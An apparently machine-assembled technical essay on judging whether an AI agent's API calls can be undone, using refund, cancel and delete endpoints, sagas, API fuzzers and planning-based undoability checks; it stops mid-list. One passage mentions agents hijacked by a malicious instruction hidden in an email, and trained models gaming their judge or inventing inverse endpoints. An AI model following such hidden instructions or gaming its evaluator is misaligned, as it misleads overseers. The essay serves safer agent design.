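# Inferring whether a remote action can be reversed from an API's undo, cancel, delete and refund endpoints

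## What reversal endpoints are and why the question arises

A reversal endpoint is an operation in a remote service's API that appears to take back the effect of another operation in the same API. Payment services usually have a refund operation as well as one that charges a card, and booking services have a cancel operation as well as one that makes the booking. Undo, delete, void and restore operations are other examples. Developers have written code around such pairs for decades. The question of what the pairs show about reversibility arose when AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools) began to place orders and send messages through other companies' systems. Whoever sets an agent's permissions wants to know which of its mistakes someone could take back, and the service's list of operations is often the only evidence available.

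Take a small online shop that has given an agent a tool named `charge_customer`. A reviewer has to decide whether the agent may call the tool on its own or must wait for a person to approve each call. The reviewer opens the tool's code and finds this:

```
def charge_customer(customer_id, amount):
    return http.post("/payments",
                     {"customer": customer_id, "amount": amount})
```

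The tool only sends one request over the network and returns the reply. Developers call this kind of code a wrapper, because it wraps a remote operation in a function that the agent can call by name. With the address changed to `/messages` and the amount replaced by text, almost the same code would send a customer a message instead of moving money. If the tool edited a file on the shop's own computer, the reviewer could follow the code to the point where it writes and check whether it saves a copy first. Here, the reviewer can follow the code only as far as the network request, and cannot read the programs that carry out that request.

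### Requests, endpoints and the provider's list

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. On the web, each request has an address and a method, which specifies the kind of request. An endpoint is one combination of the two, so `GET /payments` and `POST /payments` are different endpoints at the same address. According to MDN's *HTTP request methods*, a page in a widely used reference for web developers, GET retrieves data, POST submits something and often changes state on the server, PUT replaces what is stored at the address, and DELETE deletes it. PATCH changes only some fields of an existing record.

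The method therefore gives the reviewer only a weak first hint, because a POST can save a draft or move money. Providers can also break the conventions for these methods. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* says the application on the server is responsible for keeping a "safe" method such as GET free of side effects, since the web server software cannot enforce this. A badly built online shop could place an order in response to a GET.

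Providers usually publish more than that, and many describe all their endpoints in one machine-readable file, most often in the OpenAPI format. The OpenAPI Initiative, a Linux Foundation project, says the format lets people and computers find out what a service can do without seeing its source code. The Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.1.1* says such a file describes "the surface of an API and its semantics", where the semantics are whatever the provider chose to write about each call. After finding nothing useful in the wrapper, the reviewer turns to the endpoint set, meaning all the operations that the service documents.

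Suppose the shop's service documents eight endpoints, where `{id}` stands for the number of a particular order or customer:

| Endpoint | What a successful call does |
|---|---|
| `POST /orders` | places an order |
| `POST /orders/{id}/cancel` | cancels that order |
| `POST /payments` | charges a customer's card |
| `POST /refunds` | sends money back for an earlier payment |
| `POST /customers` | creates a customer record |
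| `PATCH /customers/{id}` | changes fields in that record |
| `DELETE /customers/{id}` | deletes that record |
| `POST /messages` | sends a message to a customer |

The reviewer can now look for pairs of endpoints. `POST /payments` is the forward operation, the call whose effects someone may later want to reverse, and `POST /refunds` looks like its reversal endpoint. Orders have a cancel call and customer records have a delete call, but `POST /messages` has no matching reversal call. It is sensible to guess that a refund call reverses a payment, since providers build refund operations because payments go wrong, and merchants would complain if the operation did nothing.

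*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will perform it. It proposes letting the agent act first and having a person check afterwards, which is tolerable only if the person can undo mistakes. When the agent makes a web request, the GoEx runtime looks in a table for the call that reverses it. If the table has no entry, the runtime asks a language model to propose one and records whether the proposal worked, so that it can use the result next time.

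The paper states that a proposed reversal is not guaranteed to work. Its approach is to let the model be wrong at most once for each new API call, which is reasonable when the error is a stray chat message but not when it is a large payment. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to the calls listed there.

*GoEx* also warns that endpoint names can be misleading. In the workplace chat service Slack, "delete message" is not simply the reverse of "send message", because the delete call may take the number of messages to remove as an argument. With the wrong number, it would delete messages the agent never sent. Where no undo exists, as with an email after a short time has passed, Patil and colleagues instead limit what the agent can access.

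### Exact reversal, compensation and residue

"Undo" covers at least two different outcomes, and the difference decides what a reversal endpoint is worth to the reviewer.

An exact reversal gives every property that matters its earlier value and leaves no outside effect. Suppose the agent uses `PATCH /customers/{id}` to switch off a customer's newsletter setting, notices the error, and switches it on again before any newsletter has gone out. The customer missed nothing and the setting is as it was. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, write the condition as an equation. An action *a* is reversible if there is an action *a*⁻¹ such that

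exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

The circle means the action on the right runs first, and "id" is the identity, the operation that changes nothing. Doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ must leave the world as if neither had happened.

The equation is very demanding if read literally. The shop's database probably stores the time of each record's last change, and the second PATCH will not restore the old time. The definition includes the words "that matters" because someone has to choose the list of properties that a reversal must restore, called the projection, and ignore the rest. In *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of the theory, Colombo and Pace (2011) use a stricter standard, reserving "rollback" for a perfect reversal that leaves no evidence of the original action or of the reversal. A service that logs every request could rarely meet that standard.

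What an exact reversal takes in practice is set out by Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, who propose a scale of reversibility for agents' tools. They list three requirements:

1. Someone has recorded the pre-state, the state just before the forward operation, in full.
2. The agent, or whoever is acting, already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
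3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can satisfy the first requirement and fail the other two. The newsletter example meets all three only because the agent knew the old setting, had permission to change it, and acted quickly. An endpoint in the provider's list can help only with the second requirement, and may not do even that if the agent's credentials don't cover the call.

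Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. If a shop charges a customer £40 by mistake and then refunds it, the balance is right again, but the statement shows two transactions instead of none. Colombo and Pace point out that even without a fee, transferring money between bank accounts and back leaves an account distinguishable from one that never took part. Often there is a fee, such as the airline cancellation charges described on the reference site Enterprise Integration Patterns.

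Zhai and colleagues call an action compensable when it has no exact inverse but some further action leaves the world in an acceptable state. Whether a state is acceptable depends on who judges it. A shop may consider the matter settled by a refund after three days, while the customer whose rent payment bounced in the meantime does not. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want the cost of compensation and the tolerable leftover effects stated in advance, and they add that a refund or delete operation alone does not show that the consequences are bounded.

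Those leftovers are the residue, meaning whatever remains of the forward operation or its reversal after the reversal has succeeded. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who buys goods and later returns them. Before the return, the sale leads the store to order more stock from its supplier, and the store adds the customer to its mailing list. The store settles the money with a refund or store credit, but its policy determines whether it also cancels the supplier order or takes the customer off the list. The paper describes compensation as working on the meaning of the data to reach a consistent state, which may differ from the state the store would have been in without the sale.

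Residue can also be small, technical and easy to overlook. Zhai and colleagues give creating and deleting a file as a standard exact pair, and most people would say the same of creating and dropping a database table. Waghmare and Sufi tried the table version in SQLite, a small database engine. An ordinary table left nothing behind in the data they compared, but a table with automatic row numbering left an empty bookkeeping table that the engine had created and did not remove. That seems unlikely to harm anyone, but "create" and "delete" cancel out only if the system built nothing else along the way, and you can't tell from the names whether it did.

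Rewinding an agent is different from reversing its actions. An agent's context, the text it is working from, is data that software can always cut back to an earlier point. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for self-extending agents, has a separate class for effects where the runtime can restore the agent's own state but the result may already be visible outside the runtime. An "undo" button of this kind may return the agent to the moment before it charged a card without refunding the charge.

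### Where compensation comes from

The idea of settling for a counter-action is much older than web APIs. Databases have long offered transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or none do. Until a transaction commits, the database can undo all of its changes. To make that possible, the database typically locks the data in use, so a transaction that runs for hours keeps shorter ones waiting.

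Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed breaking a long-lived transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other work could run between them. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to amend the part that did. The drawback is that each step commits as soon as it finishes, so other programs can see its results and act on them before anyone knows whether the whole saga will succeed. Colombo and Pace trace the idea of compensation to earlier work by Davies in 1973 and Gray in 1981, which Garcia-Molina and Salem turned into a procedure.

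The survey's worked example is an online bookshop, which is similar enough to the shop API for the example to apply here. The bookshop takes the books out of stock, packs them while charging the customer, then arranges a courier. If the courier booking fails, the compensations generally run in the reverse of the original order. The shop refunds the customer and unpacks the books, then puts them back into stock. Order matters because stock should not go up while the books are still sealed in a parcel. The last compensation also includes an email telling the customer that the order failed, which has no counterpart in the original sequence. Reverse order is usual but not required, and Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* allows undo steps to run in a different order or in parallel.

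*How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, by Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau, describes a transfer in which the debit at one bank succeeds and the credit at another fails. The program running the transfer cannot erase the debit at the first bank, so it has to issue a new credit there. Cloudflare Workflows lets developers attach a compensating function to each step. If the workflow fails, the system runs these functions in the reverse of the order in which the steps started. It may run one even for the step that failed, because a payment provider can take the money and then lose the connection before it replies. If a compensating function still fails after its retries, the system does not run the remaining ones.

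In all of these designs, the developer of the forward step also writes or at least picks its compensation, and knows what the step was for and what the business would count as settled. The reviewer starts instead from the shop's endpoint list. The provider created `POST /refunds` for its own reasons, perhaps to let merchants handle returned goods, and the reviewer has to work out whether it would also reverse a charge that an agent should never have made.

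### Two questions about every pair

The reviewer has to determine whether the endpoint set shows that an effect can be reversed, and whether a successful reversal call would remove all of that effect.

Much work on agents assumes that we already know which actions can be reversed. Zhai and colleagues argue that reversibility limits how well an agent can adapt when its user changes course midway, and that a better planner cannot raise that limit. Only different tools can, such as APIs with added compensation endpoints. The proof follows directly from their definitions, so the result depends on classifying each action correctly. Their benchmark uses simulated tools that are already labelled by class, but a real API description has no such labels unless the provider adds them.

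For `charge_customer`, the answer to the first question is plausibly yes, because the list includes a refund call. But Waghmare and Sufi consider the existence of an undo command insufficient justification for letting an agent act autonomously. The refund leaves the original charge on the statement and does nothing about an overdraft that the charge may have caused. For a tool built on `POST /messages`, the list gives the reviewer no candidate for a reversal call. Even if the provider added `DELETE /messages/{id}`, the customer might read the message before it was deleted.

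## Matching each operation to its reversal endpoint

With only eight endpoints, the reviewer could find the shop's refund call by reading down the list. A large service may document hundreds, and an agent often has tools for several services at once. A person or a program working through that many operations needs a fixed procedure:

1. Read the API description and list every operation with its inputs and outputs.
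2. Set aside the operations that only read data.
3. For each operation that writes, look for a call that might take its effect back.
4. Record the candidate together with the evidence for it.

Matching produces a list of candidates to investigate. Even when a match is correct, the service may refuse the reversal call, or the reversal may leave many of the original operation's effects in place.

### Listing the operations and setting aside the reads

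An OpenAPI file gives each operation's method and path, the parameters it takes, and the schema (the field names and types) of the data it accepts and returns. It usually also gives a short name, called the operation ID, and a line or two of prose. *CRUDinfer* (Pasqua, Corradini and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of VAmPI, an open-source API for managing the users and books of a library. Its `register_new_user` operation is a POST to `/users/register` and accepts a user object containing a username and a password. Its `delete_user` operation is a DELETE to `/users/{username}`.

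Counting every GET as a read and everything else as a write is quick but unreliable, because providers often break the conventions. Pasqua and colleagues cite a study by Dey and others in which 8% of production API operations did something other than what their method implies, and they describe a delete operation behind a GET as a common mistake. A reviewer who sorts by method alone would count such a delete as a read and miss it. It is safer to treat any GET with a verb like "delete" or "send" in its path or operation ID as a write until someone has checked it.

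The paper's tool, also named CRUDinfer, checks this by calling the API. (CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete.) It starts with the meaning that the method suggests and tests it with a short sequence of calls. To confirm that an operation creates something, the tool calls it and then uses a read operation to see whether a new item has appeared. It must confirm the read operation first, so it works in rounds, starting with the operations that are easiest to call. When a test fails, it tries another meaning, and it reports any operation whose meaning it could not confirm.

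On the benchmark APIs, CRUDinfer's precision (the share of its labels that were correct) was above 95%. Pasqua and colleagues also gave it labels that other programs had inferred from the API description alone. CRUDinfer improved the precision of labels from older language-processing techniques by 38.8% and of labels from a large language model by 15.1%. The language model got some labels wrong even though it is easier to tell whether an operation creates or deletes something than to tell what would reverse it. Testing creates and deletes actual records, so the reviewer would want a test account.

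### Paths and action names

The simplest matching rule uses only the paths. By convention, an API has one path for a collection, such as `/customers`, and one for each item in it, such as `/customers/{id}`. A POST to the collection's path creates an item, and a DELETE to the item's path removes it. The program therefore adds an identifier to the end of a POST's path and checks whether the API description lists a DELETE there. For `POST /customers`, it finds `DELETE /customers/{id}`.

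The rule fails on VAmPI because adding an identifier to `/users/register` gives `/users/register/{username}`, which does not exist. A person reading the list would easily pair the create and delete calls. A looser rule could compare only the first part of the path, `/users`, but it would produce more wrong pairs. Some services also create items with PUT, where the caller chooses the item's name and includes it in the path. The create and delete calls then have the same path, and a program that looks only at POST misses the pair.

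Providers often give other kinds of reversal a verb of their own, either at the end of the path or in the operation ID. These are some common pairs:

| Forward operation | Verbs that suggest a reversal |
|---|---|
| create, place, book | delete, cancel |
| charge, authorize | refund, void |
| delete, trash | restore, undelete |
| archive | unarchive |
| enable, subscribe | disable, unsubscribe |

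A verb like "unarchive" contains the name of the operation it reverses. "Cancel" is vaguer because a caller might cancel an order, a subscription or a running job, so the reviewer has to check the rest of the path to see which. The same verb can also be both an operation and a reversal. A delete call reverses a create call, but it is also a write that someone may want to reverse with a restore call.

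There is no readily available count of how many create operations in public API descriptions have a delete counterpart, so it is unclear how often the path rule finds one. Such a count could use the more than one million OpenAPI artifacts that Serbout collected from GitHub for a doctoral thesis on how web APIs are designed and change over time. *Structural Patterns Mining in Web APIs*, a slide presentation, lists the layouts that recur in such files. One is the "appendable" collection, where callers can read and add items but have no delete call. The count would have to allow for the range of Serbout's data, from early sketches to the APIs of major providers. It would also need a better method than the path rule, which would treat `POST /users/register` as a create operation that nobody can reverse.

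### Following an identifier from one call to the next

A reversal call has to specify what it reverses. To delete a customer, the caller needs that customer's identifier, which usually comes from the reply to the call that created the record. If one operation returns an identifier and another requires it, the two probably concern the same object, even if their paths look different.

Developers of testing tools worked out how to find such links to help them look for bugs. One of these tools, RESTler, is a fuzzer, which tests a service by sending it many automatically generated requests. Random requests achieve little against a service that stores data, because most of them refer to things that don't exist. *REST-ler* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2018) introduced the tool and illustrated it with a blog service that has five operations. `POST /blog/posts/` creates a post and returns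 its `id`. GET, PUT and DELETE requests to `/blog/posts/{id}` all need that `id`, and another GET lists all the posts.

RESTler begins by reading the API description, before it sends any requests. For each request *r* it works out CONSUMES(*r*), the set of objects that the request requires. For each sequence of requests *s* it works out PRODUCES(*s*), the set of objects that the responses in the sequence supply. It may add *r* to the end of *s* only if

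CONSUMES(*r*) ⊆ PRODUCES(*s*)

Earlier responses must supply every object that a new request needs. Creating a blog post requires no existing object, so a sequence can begin with the POST. The DELETE needs the `id` from the POST's response, so it can follow the POST but cannot come first. The paper calls this link a producer-consumer dependency.

RESTler then runs the sequences. If a call destroys an object, later requests that refer to it fail, and RESTler discards the sequences containing those requests. The failures are useful evidence of which calls remove objects for a person looking for reversals.

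Data-flow links narrow the search to calls that act on the right object, but the method, name or documentation has to indicate which call reverses the effect. In the blog service, GET, PUT and DELETE all take the `id` that the POST returned, but only DELETE removes the post. The reviewer can require both kinds of evidence before recording a strong candidate.

Dependency inference also depends on the quality of the API description. The later conference paper, *RESTler* (2021), reports tests of the tool on three Microsoft Azure services and one Office 365 service. RESTler missed links because some APIs did not follow the usual conventions and some descriptions were incomplete. It lists the dependencies it could not resolve, and the user can supply them by annotating the description. The Azure services also created resources through PUT requests in which the caller chose the name, so a program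 that looks for identifiers only in responses can miss them. VAmPI's usernames raise the same difficulty, since the person registering the user supplies the name.

*Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022) is more critical. It describes the rules in RESTler and a similar tool, RestTestGen, as simple and inaccurate, so they invent links and miss real ones. It says better tools should avoid errors such as linking two operations merely because both require the same parameter, when neither supplies it. The paper suggests training a classifier on several features together, including the HTTP method, shared parameters and field types.

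RESTler deletes objects to stay within resource quotas. Cloud accounts limit how many resources a customer may create, and a fuzzer running for hours soon reaches the limit. Atlidakis and colleagues therefore added a component that tracks the objects RESTler has created and periodically deletes those it no longer needs, which keeps tests going for days. But this is a low standard for deletion, because a deleted test object only has to stop counting towards the quota, and anything else it leaves behind does not matter.

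### Prose documentation and the shop's results

Sometimes only the text of the provider's documentation connects two operations. The paths `/payments` and `/refunds` don't show a link, but the shop's documentation describes the refund call as sending money back "for an earlier payment". The text can also mention a time limit, or a type of order that the caller cannot cancel. It may be out of date, though, because a developer can change the program and forget to update the documentation. The reviewer should copy the relevant sentence into the record so that a colleague can check the interpretation or notice if the provider later changes the wording.

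To run the procedure on the shop API, suppose its description adds two details. The calls that place an order, charge a card and create a customer each return an `id`, and `POST /refunds` requires a `payment_id` and an amount. All eight endpoints write, so the second step removes none of them. The results are as follows:

| Forward operation | Candidate reversal | Evidence | What the caller must have |
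|---|---|---|---|
| `POST /orders` | `POST /orders/{id}/cancel` | path, verb, identifier, prose | the order's `id` |
| `POST /orders/{id}/cancel` | none | placing the order again creates a different order | |
| `POST /payments` | `POST /refunds` | verb, identifier, prose | the payment's `id` and the amount |
| `POST /refunds` | none | charging the card again is a new payment | |
| `POST /customers` | `DELETE /customers/{id}` | path, method, identifier, prose | the customer's `id` |
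| `PATCH /customers/{id}` | the same call with the old values | path, prose | the customer's `id` and the old values |
| `DELETE /customers/{id}` | none | creating the customer again produces a new record | |
| `POST /messages` | none | no call takes a message as its input | |

The payment row requires a little interpretation because the payment call returns `id` and the refund call takes `payment_id`. A program that matches only identical field names would not connect them, but a person or a better program would recognise that `payment_id` means the `id` of a payment.

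The last column is easy to leave out, but it can determine whether an agent could use the reversal. The wrapper `charge_customer` returns the service's reply, so the agent receives the payment's `id` and can pass it to a refund tool. If the wrapper returned only "success", the service would still have a refund endpoint, but the agent would not know which payment to refund. The problem is worse for the customer record because the shop documents no `GET /customers/{id}`, so an agent that changes a customer's address has no documented way to look up the old one first.

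Three of the four operations with no candidate reversal endpoint themselves reverse other operations. A mistaken cancel, refund or delete call may therefore have no remedy in the API, which matters if the reviewer lets the agent make these calls freely because they are meant to correct mistakes.

### Matching by language model

A language model can use all of this evidence at once and can recognise that "refund" goes with "payment" without a table of verbs, but it can also propose a plausible match that is wrong.

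The GoEx runtime stores a set of reverse calls and asks a model only when the set has no entry for a new call. Patil and colleagues let the developer decide when a new call counts as the same as a stored one. For some APIs the name of the operation may be enough, while for others the runtime should compare every parameter. The shop needs both methods, because the name is nearly enough to match a payment to a refund, but the reverse of `PATCH /customers/{id}` depends on which field the agent changed and what it contained before.

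If the developer limits GoEx to a prepared list of calls, the model cannot make up a reversal endpoint, but it can still choose the wrong call or supply the wrong argument. Any guarantee comes from the developer and is only as reliable as the developer's understanding of the API.

For databases and files, GoEx can test a proposed undo in an isolated copy before relying on it. The paper describes no such test for web requests, so a proposed reverse call is first tested when it is used to undo a real one. The paper presents a design and doesn't report how often the model proposed the right reverse call.

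*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) does report an indirect measurement. It deals with agents that have strayed from their task, for example after reading a malicious instruction hidden in an email. A separate small model reviews the agent's steps and lists the writes among them. It then names the applications involved so that the system can fetch their documentation, and uses that documentation to sort the writes into reversible and irreversible. Finally, it chooses between returning the agent to an earlier point and calling in a human.

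Their definition of an irreversible write takes account of the last column in the shop's table. A write is irreversible if no operation available to the agent at recovery time restores the earlier state using only the information the agent has then. By this standard, changing an address in the shop's customer record is irreversible for an agent that did not keep the old address, even though the PATCH call would accept it.

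El Hamraoui and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it produced several answers to each prompt and the training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Part of the score came from checks on the answer's format, and the rest came from a larger language model that judged the content. For the sorting step, the judge's instructions required the answer to cite the inverse endpoint in the documentation or explain why none exists, so a generic guess was not supposed to score well.

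The setting was AppWorld, a benchmark with about 450 APIs from nine simulated applications, including versions of Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. The evaluation used 100 prompts unseen in training, 20 for each of the five steps. On the sorting step, the judge's average score for Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model, rose from 0.72 to only 0.78 after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the step that lists the agent's writes, it rose from 0.53 to 0.90. Training seems to have improved the model's ability to extract what the agent did much more than its ability to judge what the API could reverse.

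The 0.78 is another language model's rating of the answers to 20 prompts, not the share of writes the model sorted correctly. The judge's ratings were also part of the training score, and El Hamraoui and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way may learn to produce answers the judge rates highly. They also warn that a judge unfamiliar with AppWorld's APIs may miss "invented inverse endpoints", which are reversal calls the model made up.

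Their system never executed an inverse call. It was designed to hand the case to a human if the agent had written anything while off task, and the tests of the complete system covered only episodes in which the agent had read data without changing it. So the experiments do not show whether the writes that the model classified as reversible could be reversed. As future work, the paper proposes checking each claimed inverse against the documentation. A program can do this easily by looking up the method and path in the endpoint set. The check would reject any endpoint that doesn't exist, but it would not catch a real endpoint that acts on the wrong thing.

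### False matches

When a reviewer sets an agent's permissions, a false match is usually worse than a missed one. A missed match means a person has to approve some calls the agent could have made alone, while a false match may let the agent act without approval because of an undo that does not work. Calling that undo can also do further damage.

The crudest errors come from matching calls by field name alone. Several of the shop's operations return a field called `id`, so a program that does this could pair `POST /orders` with `DELETE /customers/{id}`. An attempt to undo order 17 would then delete customer 17. To avoid this, the program must also compare the kind of object, using the path or schema name.

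A call can also act on a larger object than the one in question. Suppose the shop adds `POST /customers/{id}/addresses`, which stores a delivery address. Both this call and `DELETE /customers/{id}` require the customer's number, and deleting the customer would presumably remove the new address along with the rest of the record. Pairing these two calls is the mistake that *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* warns about, because both consume the customer's number and neither produces it. The proper candidate would delete one address and need that address's identifier.

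An endpoint can have the right verb but act on something related to what the agent needs to reverse. If a charge starts a monthly subscription, `POST /subscriptions/{id}/cancel` may stop the later charges without refunding the first. In GoEx's Slack example, the delete call removes messages, but perhaps not the one the agent sent. Deleting a sent email can also look like a reversal when it removes only the sender's copy.

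When a PUT creates an item under a name the caller chooses, a DELETE at the same address undoes it if the name was previously unused. If an item already had that name, the PUT may have replaced it, and the DELETE would then remove the replacement without restoring the original. The endpoint list may not show which case applies, so an agent should check whether the name is in use before it sends the PUT.

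### Missed matches

Many reversals have no endpoint of their own. The most common is an update that writes the old value back, as in the shop's PATCH row. A program that looks only for a different endpoint will wrongly report that `PATCH /customers/{id}` has no reversal. It should therefore consider every update call as a possible reversal of itself, and note that someone must save the old values before the first update.

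Reversing an edit may take preparation, as the blog service from the RESTler papers shows. Its PUT call requires the new text and a checksum, a short code calculated from the text being replaced. To undo a mistaken edit, an agent needs the original text, so it must have called GET before making the change. It also needs the checksum of the mistaken text, which it can get by calling GET again afterwards. (In the test version of the service, a correct checksum also triggers a bug planted for RESTler to find.) The API description lists both GET and PUT, but no single endpoint in it looks like an undo.

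Other services represent cancellation as a change to a status field. The caller sends `PATCH /orders/{id}` with `status` set to `cancelled`, and "cancel" doesn't appear in any path or operation ID. The evidence is in the schema, if the provider has listed the allowed values for `status`. Archiving often works the same way, with an `archived` field that the caller sets to true or false.

The undo can also be selected by a parameter of the forward operation. A payment service might accept `POST /payments` with a `type` field that is either `charge` or `refund`, and an order service might send every change through `POST /orders/{id}/actions` with the name of the action in the request body. Each appears in the endpoint list as one write with no counterpart. To find the undo, the program has to search the permitted values of every field for the same verbs it looks for in paths. If the provider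 declares the field as plain text without listing its values, the program can find the option only in the documentation's prose.

Misused HTTP methods also cause missed matches. If a provider puts its delete operation behind a GET, a program that sorts operations by method will discard that reversal as a read before it looks for pairs.

Finally, a reversal may need two ordinary calls and some stored data. Patil and colleagues suggest that a runtime could save a local copy of an email before deleting it. For the shop's customer records, this would mean reading and saving the whole record before the DELETE, then sending it to `POST /customers` if the deletion turned out to be a mistake. The new record would probably have a different `id`, so the reviewer should enter this as a possible repair that depends on a saved copy, and note that the shop's API has no read call for making that copy.

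## What a matching endpoint proves, and what its absence proves

The reviewer now has a refund call matched to `POST /payments` and nothing matched to `POST /messages`. How much either result proves depends on what "can be undone" means, which can't be determined from endpoint names. A usable definition comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions leading from one situation to another. Researchers in Australia applied this definition to a very similar problem with Amazon's cloud API in 2012 and 2013.

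### When an action is undoable

In a planning model, a state is the set of facts true at one moment, such as "order 17 is open". An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can run, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. Facts not included in the effects stay the same. An action may have several possible outcomes. For example, a call that starts a computer can succeed or leave the computer hung.

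Wada and Weber (2016), in *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System*, a patent, build their definition on this model. An action *a* is undoable in a state *s* if, for every state *s*′ that *a* may produce from *s*, some sequence π of available operations leads back:

π(*s*′) = *s*

The action is generally undoable if this holds in every state where its preconditions are true.

The equation from Zhai and colleagues requires a single inverse action. This definition allows any number of calls, but it also requires a way back from the bad outcomes of *a*. The calls in π can fail too, so Wada and Weber distinguish two grades of undoability. An action is strongly undoable if some plan restores the earlier state regardless of how its steps turn out, and weakly undoable if the best available plan might restore it but isn't guaranteed to. If the card company can decline a refund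 and the shop has no other way to return the money, the payment is at most weakly undoable.

### Longer plans, and plans that depend on the earlier state

The simplest reversal is one call that exactly cancels another. A robot that moves from one room to the next can move back. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) calls such an action invertible and contrasts it with a flight in a standard planning puzzle about aircraft. Flying back returns the plane to its original city, but with less fuel than it had at the start. To reverse the flight fully, the plane has to refuel, fly back and refuel again. A program that matches endpoints by name would pair the flight out with the flight back and miss the difference in fuel.

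Some actions have one reversal plan that works whatever the state was beforehand. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026), in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, call these uniformly reversible and give the example of loading a package onto a truck, which unloading always undoes. For other actions the right plan depends on the pre-state. A tiny example from Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, makes the difference easy to see. It has a single fact, *f*, and two actions:

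- `del-f` can run only when *f* is true, and makes it false.
- `add-f` can run at any time, and makes *f* true.

Running `add-f` always reverses `del-f`, but `del-f` reverses `add-f` only if *f* was false beforehand. If *f* was already true, `add-f` changed nothing, and running `del-f` to undo it wrongly makes *f* false. The state after `add-f` is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which one applies.

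Morak and colleagues restate a theorem that one fixed plan can reverse an action in every state only if the action and all the plan's steps touch nothing except facts in the action's precondition. The precondition specifies what those facts were before the action, so the action destroys no information. Many API calls fail this test. The shop's `PATCH /customers/{id}` can set a newsletter setting to off even if it was already off, so switching it on afterwards doesn't always restore the original setting. If the shop instead offered `POST /customers/{id}/unsubscribe` and rejected the call for anyone who wasn't subscribed, a successful reply would prove that the customer had been subscribed. Subscribing them again would then always restore the setting.

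Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2007), in *On Reversing Actions*, note that reversal differs from ordinary planning because the state to return to is generally unknown. They propose computing a library of reverse plans in advance, so that an agent can look one up quickly when needed. The table of reverse calls in GoEx is similar to this library but much less formal.

A plan for undoing an action can include steps that look up missing information. Daum and colleagues describe a satellite whose instrument loses its calibration when it is switched back on. To undo a switch-off, the plan has to switch the instrument on and then turn the satellite towards a calibration target, and the turn depends on where the satellite is pointing. That direction can be looked up during the plan because switching the instrument off did not move the satellite. In an API, a GET call can likewise retrieve fields that the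 forward operation left alone, but for a field that the operation overwrote, a GET afterwards returns only the new value.

An action can be undoable under the formal definition even when an agent lacks the information to undo it. For example, changing a customer's address counts as undoable even if nobody saved the old one, because for any old address there is a PATCH call that would restore it. El Hamraoui and colleagues' stricter rule, which counts only the information available at recovery time, is better for setting permissions.

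### Stopping and starting a virtual machine

A virtual machine is a computer that a cloud provider simulates in software and rents out. The provider's API will have a stop call and a start call, and any program that looks for matching endpoints would pair them. In slides for a conference talk, *Supporting Undoability in System Operations*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013) use this pair to warn that many operations only seem undoable.

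A matching endpoint may not restore properties that the provider assigns. For example, a running machine may have a dynamic network address, which the provider takes back when the machine stops. After a restart, the machine usually has a different address. It runs the same software, but a program that stored the old address can no longer reach it and may reach another customer's machine instead. The slides also list resource IDs and creation times among the properties that an administrator can't restore. The patent describes a more severe case, in which someone terminates a machine. Launching another from the same machine image (the stored template for its disk) is easy, but the old ID and public DNS name can't be recovered if other customers have used them since.

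Amazon also rents out reserved addresses, which an administrator can attach to a machine and detach. In the cloud model that Daum and colleagues examine, a stopped machine never has an address attached, so undoing a stop takes two calls if the machine had a reserved address (start it, then attach the address) and one if it had none. The start endpoint alone therefore doesn't always reverse a stop, and the calls needed depend on the machine's state before it was stopped.

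### Checking Amazon's cloud API

In *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012) wanted to give administrators an undo facility for Amazon Web Services, where a few wrong calls can delete a disk that a live system depends on. Like the reviewer, the administrators could make changes only through the API, so they could not restore the whole system from an old snapshot. A follow-up paper, *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning*, describes cloud customers as having limited visibility and indirect control, which is also true of users of most remote services.

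The system leaves Amazon's API unchanged and adds a few commands around it. A checkpoint command records the state of the customer's resources. After a mistake, a rollback command gives a planning program the current state, the recorded state and the list of operations. The planner searches for a sequence of calls that leads from the current state to the recorded one, and prepares backup branches in case a call fails.

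Weber and colleagues chose a planner because replaying the administrator's log backwards may not work. Suppose an administrator raises the size of an autoscaling group, a set of machines that Amazon keeps at a chosen number. Amazon launches the extra machines itself, so the log contains no launch calls to reverse. If the administrator terminates the extra machines by hand, Amazon replaces them, so the administrator has to lower the group's size first. The sagas described earlier don't need a planner to search for the steps because a developer writes each compensation in advance, but Weber and colleagues considered it tedious to write code for every possible case.

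The planner needs a model of what each call does. The researchers wrote one for 35 operations on machines, disks, disk snapshots, reserved addresses, security groups, autoscaling groups and tags. In a typical entry, deleting a disk requires that the disk is available and has not suffered an unrecoverable failure. Either the disk becomes deleted and unavailable, or an unrecoverable failure occurs.

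No sequence of calls can restore a deleted disk, so the system also wraps delete operations in a "pseudo-delete", which marks the disk as deleted but leaves it in place. An undelete removes the mark. The system permanently deletes the disk only when the administrator issues a commit command. A shop could wrap `DELETE /customers/{id}` the same way, by having the agent's tool set a flag and letting a person run the real deletions once a week.

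Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, the paper behind the slides, added a check that warns administrators before they act. Wada and Weber's patent gives the procedure in detail:

1. Take one operation and list the states in which it can run.
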